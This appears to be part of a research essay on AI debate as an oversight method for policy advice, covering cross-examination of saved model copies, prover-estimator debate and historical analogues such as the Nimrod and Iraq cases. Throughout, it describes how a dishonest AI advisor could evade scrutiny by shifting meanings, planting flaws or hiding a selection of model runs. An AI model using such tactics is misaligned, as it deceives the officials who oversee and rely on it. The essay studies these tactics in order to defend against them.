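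Haddon-Cave explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, that designers had placed pipes that reached 400 degrees where fuel could touch them, and that the aircraft had already leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. The safety case listed this hazard as H73, but the ministry's team rated it "Tolerable". BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards marked "Open" and another 30 percent "Unclassified", as Parallel Project Training also records. Anyone who counted these labels could have seen that the safety case did not yet show the aircraft to be safe.

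The reviewers missed this partly because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so most people involved assumed they were safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry's team also signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully. According to the review's findings, quoted in The Independent, BAE deliberately withheld the scale of the hazard and made vague recommendations for "further work". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked intelligent questions. In his speech, Haddon-Cave also blamed audits that checked only whether people had followed the process, and a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

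An advisor with an incentive to find fault might well have done better, for instance by asking why 70 percent of the hazards were unresolved. An engineer could have settled the dispute about H73 by looking under the floor of an aircraft. The case was so much less exposed to obfuscated arguments than the Iraq estimate, and it failed because nobody with a reason to object had read it properly.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. He compared a good safety case to the Pompidou Centre in Paris, which has its pipes on the outside. In a December 2009 statement on his *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety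 cases. A short document is easier to read, but it can leave out the evidence a critic needs, so the supporting files still have to be available.

### Rules that keep uncertainty visible

American intelligence agencies changed their rules after the Iraq estimate. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain how uncertain their main judgements are, separate reported information from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 20 to 45 percent for "unlikely".

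An analyst who followed these rules in 2002 could not have written flatly that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons, because nobody had direct evidence that it did. But layering can still mislead officials when analysts use a scale of this kind. In the tanker truck calculation, each step had a 70 percent chance of being right and counted as likely, but the whole chain had a 34 percent chance and counted as unlikely. A dishonest advisor could label every step correctly and leave the official to assume that the conclusion was likely too. To prevent this, an official could require advisors to state the probability of the final claim after accounting for all the layers, and to say which claims depend on a single source.

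The 2002 estimate gives reason to doubt that written standards are enough. Sherman Kent, whom the Senate committee called the founder of intelligence analysis as a profession, had asked analysts in 1964 to separate certain knowledge from reasoned judgement. The CIA's school taught new analysts to question one another's assumptions, and the committee thought this was the lesson they neglected first. The estimate gave the nuclear judgement only "moderate confidence" and recorded the dissent about the tubes, but readers could still come away with the majority's conclusion.

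There is little public evidence on whether the directive has made estimates more accurate. Most estimates stay secret, and analysts seldom learn for certain whether they were right. In early 2022, American agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but wrongly expected Ukraine's defences to collapse quickly. The same standards applied to both judgements. Because the standards require analysts to write down what a judgement depends on, they probably do more to help a critic find a weak step than to prevent mistakes.

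### What secrecy does to a debate

Recursive debate is awkward for secret evidence because it leads towards the leaves, which in a security assessment are often what the government most wants to protect. In the missile case, the honest advisor might point out that the informant left the factory in March, before the steel arrived. This is a strong objection that any official could follow, but a foreign spy who obtained the transcript would learn that the factory had an informant and roughly when he left, and might then identify him from a list of former employees.

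Debaters can reveal secrets even when nobody disputes any of the final claims in the argument. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show in a mathematical model that a debate can reach the right verdict while its transcript reveals more than answering the question required. A ministry would therefore have to protect the transcript as carefully as the evidence, so outside experts could not check the debate later.

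The simplest arrangement is to give the opponent a security clearance and hold the debate in private, but the Iraq estimate shows that a clearance is not enough. Many analysts outside the CIA had clearances, but the agency kept details about its sources from them. Energy Department experts could not take part in the tests, and the dissenters had to rely on people who disagreed with them to explain their view to the president. The White House refused to give the Senate committee the president's daily briefings on Iraq.

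An opponent in a secret debate needs the same files as its rival, permission to run its own tests and a way to address the judge directly. Giving two AI advisors the same files would be easier than briefing two teams of people, and neither advisor would have to argue with a colleague who controls its access. But a system that holds every agency's reports is a valuable target for spies, so some officials will want to limit what each advisor can read. A dishonest advisor could exploit those limits by citing a report that its rival was not allowed to open.

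A rule could require the official to ignore any evidence the opponent cannot inspect. This would prevent a repeat of the Curveball case, but the official might also have to ignore a genuine informant. A compromise is to let a trusted person with full access rule on a disputed source and tell the official only the result. The official then has to trust that person, who may work for the agency whose assessment is in dispute.

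Full access also cannot supply facts that no agency has. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks, so two advisers in Washington could have read every file without learning of them.

### How security assessments compare

The four conditions of exposure apply differently to the three kinds of analysis.

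| Condition | Economic models | Regulatory impact analyses | Security assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but not where | Sometimes, especially if the model is closed | Less often, because critics can read the analysis and comment | Seldom, because good evidence that a conclusion is wrong is rare |
| The support is too large to check in full | Usually for people, less so for AI systems with the files | Nearly always for an official | Nearly always, and much of it is secret |
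| One failed step reverses the conclusion | If the result is close to the decision threshold | If the benefit is a product or the net figure is close to zero | If judgements are layered on one source |
| No independent check the judge can follow | Usually true of forecasts | Often false, because some figures can be compared with public data | Usually true until after the decision |

Security assessments come closest to meeting the second and fourth conditions. They are also fragile when one informant is the source for a whole alleged weapons programme, as Curveball was. They usually fail the first condition. An economist can know that a jobs forecast is too high because it exceeds the number of unemployed people, but an opponent of an intelligence estimate usually only suspects that it is wrong. The argument then no longer fits the strict definition of obfuscation, but the official is in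 a worse position, because a suspicion is weaker evidence than knowledge.

Giving critics access helps with all three kinds of analysis, but least with security assessments. A ministry can publish its economic model, and agencies must by law publish most impact analyses, but a government can open its intelligence files only to a few people. They can find a planted source or a missing layer, but they cannot check what the other state has hidden.

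The known cases probably make obfuscated arguments look rarer in this field than they are. Investigators can report only the flaws they find, and they usually investigate only after a disaster or a war. If an estimate wrongly warned that a neighbour had a missile programme and the government imposed sanctions, the absence of missiles would look like proof that the sanctions had worked.

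## What cross-examination can and cannot expose

Cross-examination means questioning witnesses about what they have already said. If someone had asked for the basis of the 2002 Iraq estimate's claim about 500 metric tons of chemical agents, the answers would have led back to evidence about a tanker truck. Researchers have adapted cross-examination for debates between AI systems, where the questioner, unlike a lawyer, can question a copy of the witness from earlier in the debate, before it saw the later arguments.

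### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues introduced the rule in their physics debates because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. Between AI advisors it works as follows:

1. Whenever an advisor makes a statement, the system keeps a copy of the advisor as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks one of those statements and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
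3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened after the statement, so it does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute.
4. The opponent may put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, none of which sees the others' answers.
5. The opponent picks one answer and quotes it to the judge in place of an argument of its own.

The questioning happens outside the debate, so the judge reads only what the opponent quotes. It is also easy to do with a language model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that nobody has to store a second system, because running the same model without the later messages in its input has the same effect.

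Asking ten copies of an advisor the same question can reveal that it has not settled on one answer. If each copy gives one meaning of a phrase 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time, there is a 97 percent chance that the ten copies will give both. This method can also hurt an honest advisor. If it misspeaks in one answer out of 20, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten copies will misspeak. The opponent can then quote only that answer, so an official should ask to see all ten.

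### Why changing the definition stops working

In the debate about prime numbers, the dishonest debater had to defend a count of five primes up to 10. It counted three up to 5 and claimed two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the second claim is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range.

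Without cross-examination, the debater can wait to see which part of the argument the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that defends that part. A saved copy has to choose a meaning before the attack. In this case it answered that "between" meant above 5 and no higher than 10, so the honest debater attacked the count. If it had chosen the other meaning, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

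The same trick works with any claim that is true in one sense and supports the conclusion in another, provided that no single sense does both. Once the advisor has to pick a meaning first, one of its two steps fails and the opponent knows which. An advisor that answers at random contradicts itself, and the opponent can quote the contradiction. An advisor can also refuse to commit, for instance by replying that it isn't right to call the claim true or false. Barnes and colleagues point out that it then can't rely on the claim, because the opponent can show the judge that reply.

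They were hopeful about the rule but thought that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists cross-examination among the debate rules that complexity theorists could help improve.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The 2018 result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE depends on debaters being able to describe each halfway point to the judge. This is easy when counting primes, because the halfway claim is a single number. Suppose instead that the dispute is about the result of a very long computation whose memory at any moment holds more than the judge could read in the whole debate. The dishonest debater has to say what was in memory halfway through, but can give only a short description that fits many different memory contents.

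In the first round, the opponent can find the half that contains the mistake. It knows the correct memory contents at the halfway point and the contents that would have been needed to produce the false result. These differ in at least one bit, so the opponent asks about that bit and attacks whichever half the answer makes false. From the second round on, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague too. An enormous number of memory contents fit each one, and no manageable number of questions will show the opponent which half contains the mistake.

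Saved copies of the dishonest debater solve this. A copy saved at the start of the debate has no information about which part of the computation will be disputed, so its answer about, say, the 17th bit of memory at step one million cannot depend on that. Its answers to all such questions amount to a complete record of the computation, though nobody has written it down. Since the final result is wrong, the record must break the computer's rules somewhere. The opponent steers the debate to that place, and the judge compares a few bits. If the dishonest debater then denies one of those bits, the opponent quotes the copy's answer.

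With this rule, debate reaches NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check step by step, though the proofs may be exponentially long. For a question 100 bits long, the proof might have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. The result resembles a theorem László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990. They showed that a judge can also settle any question in NEXP by questioning two witnesses with unlimited computing power in separate rooms. The witnesses can't adjust their answers to each other's, just as a saved copy can't adjust its answers to the later debate.

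In *Debate is efficient with your time*, cross-examination means only that the opponent names one wrong step in a written-out computation, and the judge has little to check. For a computation of s steps, the judge needs to look at no more than about log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion.

All of these results depend on the opponent knowing which of the billion steps is wrong, which is the hard part. In the NEXP argument, the opponent must also predict how saved copies would answer an exponential number of questions and search those answers for the flaw. An opponent with unlimited computing power can do that. Doubly-efficient debate spares the honest debater this work only for arguments that someone could write out in full, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors list obfuscated arguments as an open problem.

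Barnes and colleagues also expected a problem in training. A debater's copies must give consistent answers, but the debater gains if its opponent, which is also a copy, cannot predict them. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they cannot secretly agree on one. Each team can work out and beat any rule the other uses to coordinate. The researchers think the game has no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change), so a system trained on it might never settle down.

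### Teammates and backtracking

Human debaters can't be copied, so the OpenAI team needed substitutes for copies in its experiments with people. One was backtracking. If a debater got an unexpected answer, the debate went back to the round in which the opponent had made the statement in question. The opponent confirmed the answer, and both sides replayed the debate from there. When a debate ran to the end without backtracking, each side had correctly predicted every answer it used, much as if both had committed to their answers at the start. The method relies on good faith, since a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back.

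The other substitute was a teammate, who answered questions about a debater's earlier statement after reading the debate only up to that statement. This encourages debaters to write clear notes about what they mean, because a teammate who has to guess will probably give the wrong answer.

In an earlier version of cross-examination, Alice could issue a challenge if she suspected that Bob had changed his meaning. Bob and his partner would answer the same question, but his partner would have read only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner would then read the whole debate and both answers, and Alice's team would win if she correctly guessed which answer came from Bob's partner. Readers of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues soon found ways to abuse this. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always issue the challenge. One reader suggested asking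 only yes-or-no questions and letting Alice win whenever the two answers differed, but then admitted that a sufficiently obscure question could lead an honest Bob and his partner to give different answers.

A ministry might need these substitutes even if its advisors are AI systems, because a company may not let it question an old version of its system. A second analyst from the same company or department, who has read the analysis but not the objections, could answer instead. If an honest advisor faces a rival from another company rather than a copy of itself, it cannot predict the rival's answers and will have to ask many more questions.

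### "Exposed workers"

Cross-examination works well on the argument for the solvent limit if the flaw is a phrase with two meanings. Suppose also that 150,000 of the 300,000 workers handle the solvent and breathe 40 parts per million on average, while the other 150,000 only work near it and breathe 10, which already meets the limit. The dishonest advisor claims that the limit covers 300,000 exposed workers and that exposed workers breathe 40 parts per million. Each claim is true under a different meaning of "exposed", and combining them gives an estimate of 90 cases prevented a year.

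| Meaning of "exposed" | Workers | Average now, parts per million | Cases prevented a year | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the solvent | 150,000 | 40 | 45 | $450 million |
| Handles it or works near it | 300,000 | 25 | 45 | $450 million |
| First meaning for the average, second for the number of workers | 300,000 | 40 | 90 | $900 million |

If either meaning of "exposed" is used throughout, the benefit falls below the $550 million cost. The honest advisor questions a copy of its rival, saved when the rival first gave the number of workers: "Does 'exposed' include people who work near the solvent but never handle it?" If the copy says yes, the honest advisor shows that the survey behind the average of 40 left those people out. If it says no, the honest advisor shows that the limit covers only 150,000 exposed workers. The official can follow either reply without knowing epidemiology.

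Even if nobody has noticed that the word has two meanings, a general question such as "Whom did the survey measure?" may bring this out. If a copy can't answer, the official at least learns which document to open.

### An error that neither side can locate

Now suppose that everyone uses "exposed workers" in the same sense and the estimate of 90 cases is still twice the true figure. The mistake is in the exposure survey, the medical study or the assumption about employers' compliance, and neither advisor knows which. The honest advisor questions ten copies of its rival:

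- Asked what workers breathe now, all ten say 40 parts per million.
- Asked why they prefer that survey to the one that found 25, they say that it covered a more typical mix of workplaces.
- Asked how many cases a reduction of 10 parts per million prevents, they say one per 10,000 workers a year, and name the study.
- Asked which step is most likely to be wrong, they say that they don't know.

These answers are consistent with one another, and the last one is true. The copies agree because the advisor has a single, fully specified argument and never needs to change that argument's meaning. The advisor cannot reveal where the mistake is because it doesn't know. An honest advisor defending a sound analysis would give the same kind of answers, including the last.

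*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI system answers. A question that asks for clarification does not count, though it can help someone decide what to check. The paper's example is a conference schedule that must meet a list of J requirements. If the organiser tests one of them at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with a probability of at least 1/J. For the solvent argument, J is 64, the number of leaves.

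Copies can help make such a check fair. In one rule from Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. Adding the two numbers and dropping any whole part gives a result that neither side can steer. An official could use that number to choose the leaf, so a dishonest advisor could not direct the check towards its best evidence. The chance of finding the false leaf would still be 1 in 64.

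When Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in late 2020, their debate rules already included cross-examination, but they listed it only as the solution to ambiguity.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a different kind of questioning that might expose more. When one debater splits a problem into parts, the other may challenge it to solve related problems, to show that problems of that kind can be solved at all. This would help against the claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor above or below some number X. The opponent could multiply two large primes of its own and ask the dishonest debater on which side of X the smaller one lies. If the debater cannot answer, it has no method for telling, so its confidence about RSA-2048 is unfounded.

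In the solvent case, the official could give both advisors exposure records from an industry with a complete disease registry, withhold the number of cases and ask them to estimate it. If the dishonest advisor's method gave twice the true number, the official would have good reason to doubt the estimate of 90. But the advisor could reply that the two industries differ. Few chemicals have a complete registry anywhere, and the test checks the method as a whole rather than the data specific to the solvent. It would catch a faulty medical study used in both estimates but miss a bad survey used only for the solvent.

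### What questions can still bring out

An honest advisor that cannot find the false step can still ask its rival how it came to believe each step, where the numbers came from and how sure it is of them, but a dishonest rival will expect such questions.

A copy saved before the advisors received their sides has no assigned position that would favor one survey over the other. If it estimates average exposure at somewhere between 25 and 40 parts per million, and the advisor later insists on 40, the official can see that the advisor became certain only after being assigned a side. Asking before sides are assigned is practical. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports experiments in which models chose a position before the debate began and were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

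A company that wants the limit can defeat cross-examination by training or instructing its system to prefer the higher survey from the beginning, so that every copy sincerely says 40. Obfuscated arguments also tend to use steps that are about as likely to be true as false, so early copies may split evenly, which is little evidence of who is right. An advisor that adopted a step only because its argument needed one is not necessarily dishonest, since an honest advisor that reached its answer by intuition may have to do the same.

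Questions about where a number came from are more useful. They show when two figures rest on the same survey and when a "finding" is an expert panel's guess. In the Iraq estimate, they would have led to Curveball. A prepared advisor will choose numbers from respectable sources, which is easy when there are two published surveys to pick from. It can also have a separate system run several hundred versions of a model and pass on only the one with the highest result. The advisor can then truthfully tell the official that it knows of no other version. The official can get round this by asking for the complete log of the work, which does not depend on what the advisor remembers.

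The honest advisor can also ask how likely each step is to be right and multiply the probabilities, as with the layered judgements on Iraq. If the rival's copies give each of three independent, necessary steps an 80 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has only about a 51 percent chance, however sure the rival claims to be. A rival who expected the question would say 97 percent for each step, which gives 91 percent. Nobody could show that 97 was too high without knowing how often such claims turn out to be true.

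An honest advisor that admits to 80 percent confidence will look weaker than one that claims near certainty. Barnes and Christiano found this problem in their own scoring. If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99 percent, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98 times out of 100. They changed the scoring so that an overconfident debater loses heavily the other two times. That penalty needs many cases to work, and an official deciding on one solvent limit has only one.

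### Mock jurors and expert witnesses

Courts have relied on cross-examination for centuries. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert evidence out of trials, and said that if some got through, cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions would limit the damage. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of the 30 years since testing whether these safeguards work, and she reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

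In a typical experiment, people acting as jurors read or hear a trial in which an expert relies on a study. The researchers give some jurors a sound study and others a flawed one, and vary whether a well-informed lawyer or a second expert points out the flaw. If the safeguard works, jurors should trust the flawed study less than they would without it, and the sound study no less.

| Flaw in the evidence | Safeguard | Did it help jurors tell good evidence from bad? |
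|---|---|---|
| No control group | Cross-examination | Yes |
| A measure that does not capture what it claims to | Cross-examination | No |
| An unreliable psychological test | Cross-examination | No |
| A tester who knew what result to expect | Cross-examination | No |
| A second factor that could explain the result | Opposing expert | No |
| Unreliable evidence | Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | Yes |

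The most discouraging result comes from Chorn and Kovera's 2019 study, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* In the study, 192 mock jurors considered testimony from an expert who had measured a person's intelligence. Under questioning, the expert stated how reliable the test was. In some versions she also admitted that it might be invalid, because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought needed remedial classes. Jurors who heard these answers were no better at judging the test. Chorn and Kovera allow that other questions might have worked, but they couldn't say what else a lawyer could have asked.

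Professionals did little better. In the same study, 111 judges and 95 lawyers read a summary of the expert's evidence, and the quality of the testing did not affect whether the judges admitted the evidence. In an earlier study by Kovera and colleagues, 95 percent of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude an opposing expert, however good the research was. They planned to question the methods of the sound study as often as those of the flawed ones, so an official could not infer from such questions that a study was flawed.

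In experiments by Levett and Kovera, jurors who heard an opposing expert came to doubt both experts, whether or not the first one's research was sound. In a ministry, similar distrust would favour the existing policy.

Some evidence is more favourable. In a mock trial with 155 participants, an opposing expert persuaded jurors to discount an invalid comparison of hair samples, but the judge's instructions made no difference. Jurors also seem to understand questions about how an expert reached an opinion better than questions about research design. *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Scurich and Thompson, 2019) studied real jurors at a county courthouse. They trusted a forensic expert less, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted that his conclusion was subjective or that he had seen irrelevant information that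 might have biased him.

Scurich and Thompson add that experts can protect themselves by arranging not to see such information. This is worth encouraging because it makes the evidence both better and harder to attack. An agency could have one team choose between the exposure surveys without telling it which choice would justify the limit.

These experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways, because the trials were short and invented, and mock jurors, unlike officials, could not ask a statistician for help. But they were easier than a debate about an obfuscated argument because the questioner always knew what was wrong with the evidence. In Chorn and Kovera's study, the expert also conceded the flaw aloud.

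### Hearings about peanut butter

In the United States, some statutes require an agency to hold a trial-like hearing before it makes a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 entitles a party at such a hearing to whatever cross-examination is needed "for a full and true disclosure of the facts". Lawyers call this formal rulemaking, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to set food standards this way.

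Critics often cite the FDA's peanut butter rule. In 1959 the agency proposed that anything sold as peanut butter should be at least 95 percent peanuts. Manufacturers, who were replacing some of the peanuts with cheaper oils and sweeteners, objected. The argument narrowed to whether the minimum should be 90 percent or 87. The hearing filled more than 7,700 pages of transcript. A federal court upheld the 90 percent rule in 1970, and it took effect the following year, about 12 years after the first proposal.

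Critics of formal hearings say that lawyers question every witness whether or not there is anything to find, and that the side that prefers the existing rules benefits from each week of delay. The peanut butter makers could keep using their old recipes until the hearing and the appeal were over. Questioning was also poorly suited to this dispute. Chemists can measure the percentage of peanuts in a jar, but whether shoppers expect 87 or 90 percent is partly a matter of where to draw a line, and no witness was hiding the answer. In 1973 the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, so few statutes now require such hearings.

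Defenders of the procedure, such as the law professor Aaron Nielson, reply that its bad reputation comes from one notorious case, and that for the most expensive rules a better decision could be worth the delay. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required hearings with cross-examination for some rules costing over $1 billion a year, but it never became law. The US agency that limits workers' exposure to chemicals takes a middle course by letting participants question witnesses at its public hearings without holding a full trial, so a real solvent limit would probably face some questioning.

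A hearing is most useful to a critic who already has a specific objection. In 2018 an economist could have asked the government's modellers, in public, why drivers would keep 60 old cars for each new one that went unsold. Somebody who knew only that the estimate of 90 cases was too high would get the same polite, consistent answers that the ten copies gave. Saved copies answer in seconds and hundreds can answer at once, so getting answers no longer takes long. But somebody still has to read them, and two AI advisors could produce 7,700 pages of questions and replies in an afternoon.

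### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory near Boston, wanted to take scientific disputes away from officials. In 1967 he proposed an institution for judging them, later called the science court, and in 1976 a presidential advisory task force he chaired worked out the details.

Each side would have an advocate who listed the factual claims its case needed. The other side would accept or challenge each one, and a mediator would try to settle the challenged claims. Claims that remained in dispute would go to a hearing with cross-examination before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who understood the methods but had no stake in the result. The panel would publish its findings on the facts and leave policy decisions to the government. Much of this resembles recursive debate.

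The plan would help an honest advisor that has found a flaw the official would not recognise, such as the mistaken adjustment for smoking, because a panel of statisticians would understand the objection. Kantrowitz also wanted to stop scientists from presenting their politics as expertise, and thought they would be more careful if they had to defend each factual claim against an informed opponent.

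His critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the policy. For example, the seemingly technical question of whether "exposed workers" should include people who only work near a solvent determines whom the limit protects. Others worried that a panel's ruling would carry more authority than uncertain evidence deserved, or that whoever drew up the list of questions would decide the outcome. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land, but the two sides never agreed on its terms. The federal government never held one either, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

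If nobody can locate the error in the solvent estimate, a scientific panel would know no better than the honest advisor where to look. But the panel does not have to declare a winner. It could report that both surveys and both readings of the medical evidence are defensible, so the limit might prevent anywhere from about 22 to 90 cases a year. That range includes the break-even point of 55, so the official would know that the benefit was unproven, even though nobody had found a mistake. The panel might well report the same range if the estimate of 90 were sound.

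## Debates in which the opponent states probabilities instead of naming the flaw

A scientific panel that reports a range of 22 to 90 prevented cases admits that it can't say which figure is wrong. An honest advisor that admits this in an ordinary recursive debate may lose, because it must attack one branch and can only guess which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that an opponent can win by stating its doubts accurately. The prover breaks the disputed claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how probable each one is without having to name the flaw. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it can't reliably do if neither side knows where the flaw is.

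### The rules of a round

The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These may depend on one another, so it can say, for example, that exactly one of the four is false.
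4. A computer draws a true-or-false answer for every subclaim from those probabilities. A rule fixed in advance, such as "the claim is true if all its subclaims are", turns the drawn answers into an answer about the claim.
5. The prover gains points if this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
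6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that one.

After the last split, the judge decides whether the chosen leaf is true, and the debaters score in the same way. If the estimator gave the leaf a 90 percent chance of being true and the prover called that too low, the prover gains 0.1 if the leaf is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover can also gain a small amount at the start if a random draw from the estimator's opening probability agrees with the prover's answer.

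The fifth step stops the estimator from calling a claim improbable while calling everything that supports it nearly certain. But an estimator could still spread a large lie over many subclaims, making each probability only slightly wrong. To prevent this, the rules multiply the stakes each round by rho, the number that measures stability. Suppose rho is 4 and the estimator gives a true claim only a 60 percent chance, an error of 40 points. To stay consistent, it must be wrong by at least 10 points about some subclaim. An honest prover picks that subclaim, and because the next round counts four times as much, the 10-point error brings the same penalty as the 40-point error would have.

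### One false leaf among 64

Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false claim by splitting it into four subclaims, splitting one of those into four, and then splitting one of the new subclaims into four. If every subclaim were split this way, the tree would have 64 leaves, one of them false. The prover and the estimator both know that the main claim is false, but neither knows which leaf is. The estimator gives the main claim no chance of being true and divides its doubt evenly among the subclaims at each level.

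| Claim under debate | Chance of being false, according to the estimator | Weight of the score if rho is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 100% | 1/64 |
| Subclaim chosen after the first split | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Subclaim chosen after the second split | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Leaf chosen after the third split | 1/64 | 1 |

The prover's best hope is to claim that the estimator's probability for the leaf is too low. In 63 debates out of 64 the leaf is true, and the prover gains 1/64. In the remaining one the leaf is false, and the prover loses 63/64, so its average gain is zero. Claiming that the probability is too high also averages zero. The prover can't profit in the earlier rounds either, because the estimator's probabilities are consistent with one another, and it gets no starting reward because the estimator gave its answer a probability of zero.

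Under these rules, an honest prover defending a true claim against an honest estimator would receive the starting score of 1/256 every time. That is small, but a system trained on thousands of such scores would do better by giving true answers.

This method works only if the estimator knows as much as the prover. A prover that had planted the flaw could steer every round away from it, gain 1/64 each time and do better than an honest prover. A reader raised this case in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Irving replied that the method assumes two copies of the same system, or similar ones, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or at least the material it worked from. If the prover is a very different or stronger model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator cannot answer. The proof would likewise not cover two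 advisors from rival companies.

### Two guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful the estimator is and whatever it does. Here ρ is a value set by the rules and d is the number of splits. This guarantee requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument correctly and that the argument is stable enough for the chosen value of ρ.

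The estimator provably has a strategy that, against any prover, limits the prover's average score to the same 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small allowance. With ρ at 4 and three splits, a prover that is right on 70 percent of questions can average at most 0.7/256 plus the allowance. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable or nobody can answer its subclaims, so a prover can't gain from obfuscation by making its argument less stable. Researchers therefore describe stability as necessary for the method to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

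The estimator's strategy needs more computing than the prover's, and the amount rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false. Four subclaims have 16 combinations, nine have 512, and 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹, so the result is practical only for small splits. Making the allowance ten times smaller also takes about a hundred times as much computing.

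The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and nobody has those for a hard question. Developers would have to find the estimator by training, and it would have to adapt to whatever strategy the prover has settled on. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other makes its best reply.

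### What rho measures

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims are unlikely to change the conclusion. Rho is the largest factor by which errors can grow in one step up the argument tree. If rho is 4 and each subclaim's probability is off by at most 1 percentage point, the conclusion's probability is off by at most 4 points.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates this with an AI agent doing social science. A statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers support it, and the prover claims that two-thirds do. If the assumption is not justified, the prover must have wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support. The two-thirds can be divided into four separate groups of that size, any of which could overturn the conclusion if it were wrong. If each group has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so does each paper, but the conclusion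 has a 4 percent chance, which makes rho 4.

A conclusion that needs all of q claims to be true, which logicians call a conjunction, is false exactly when at least one of the claims is false. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being false, and no two are ever false together, the conclusion has a q percent chance of being false. It can't be higher, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the claims' individual chances. So rho equals q, the highest value it can have for any argument with q subclaims.

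When all claims count equally, rho is the number of claims the prover relies on, divided by the number that must fail to reverse the conclusion. A prover that claims 50 of 99 papers support its conclusion has a rho of 50, since one mistaken paper would undo the majority. When claims count differently, one lists every set of claims whose joint failure would reverse the conclusion and gives each set a weight. For each claim, the weights of the sets containing it can add up to at most 1, and rho is the largest total weight these limits allow. Mathematicians already knew this quantity as fractional block sensitivity.

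### The correction of July 2026

In a July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem, mainly by changing what counts as a small error. The 2025 version limited how wrong the estimator could be about each subclaim, given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. It also assumed that errors shrink as they move up the tree, with rho at one half.

By the old measure, a claim supported by 66 of 99 papers looks extremely safe, because 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the probability of 17 or more errors would be about 1 in 5,000. But a dishonest estimator can instead claim a 39 percent chance that 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are all wrong. This still gives each paper only a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so the prover finds only 10-point errors to challenge, while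 the estimator has cast serious doubt on a true conclusion.

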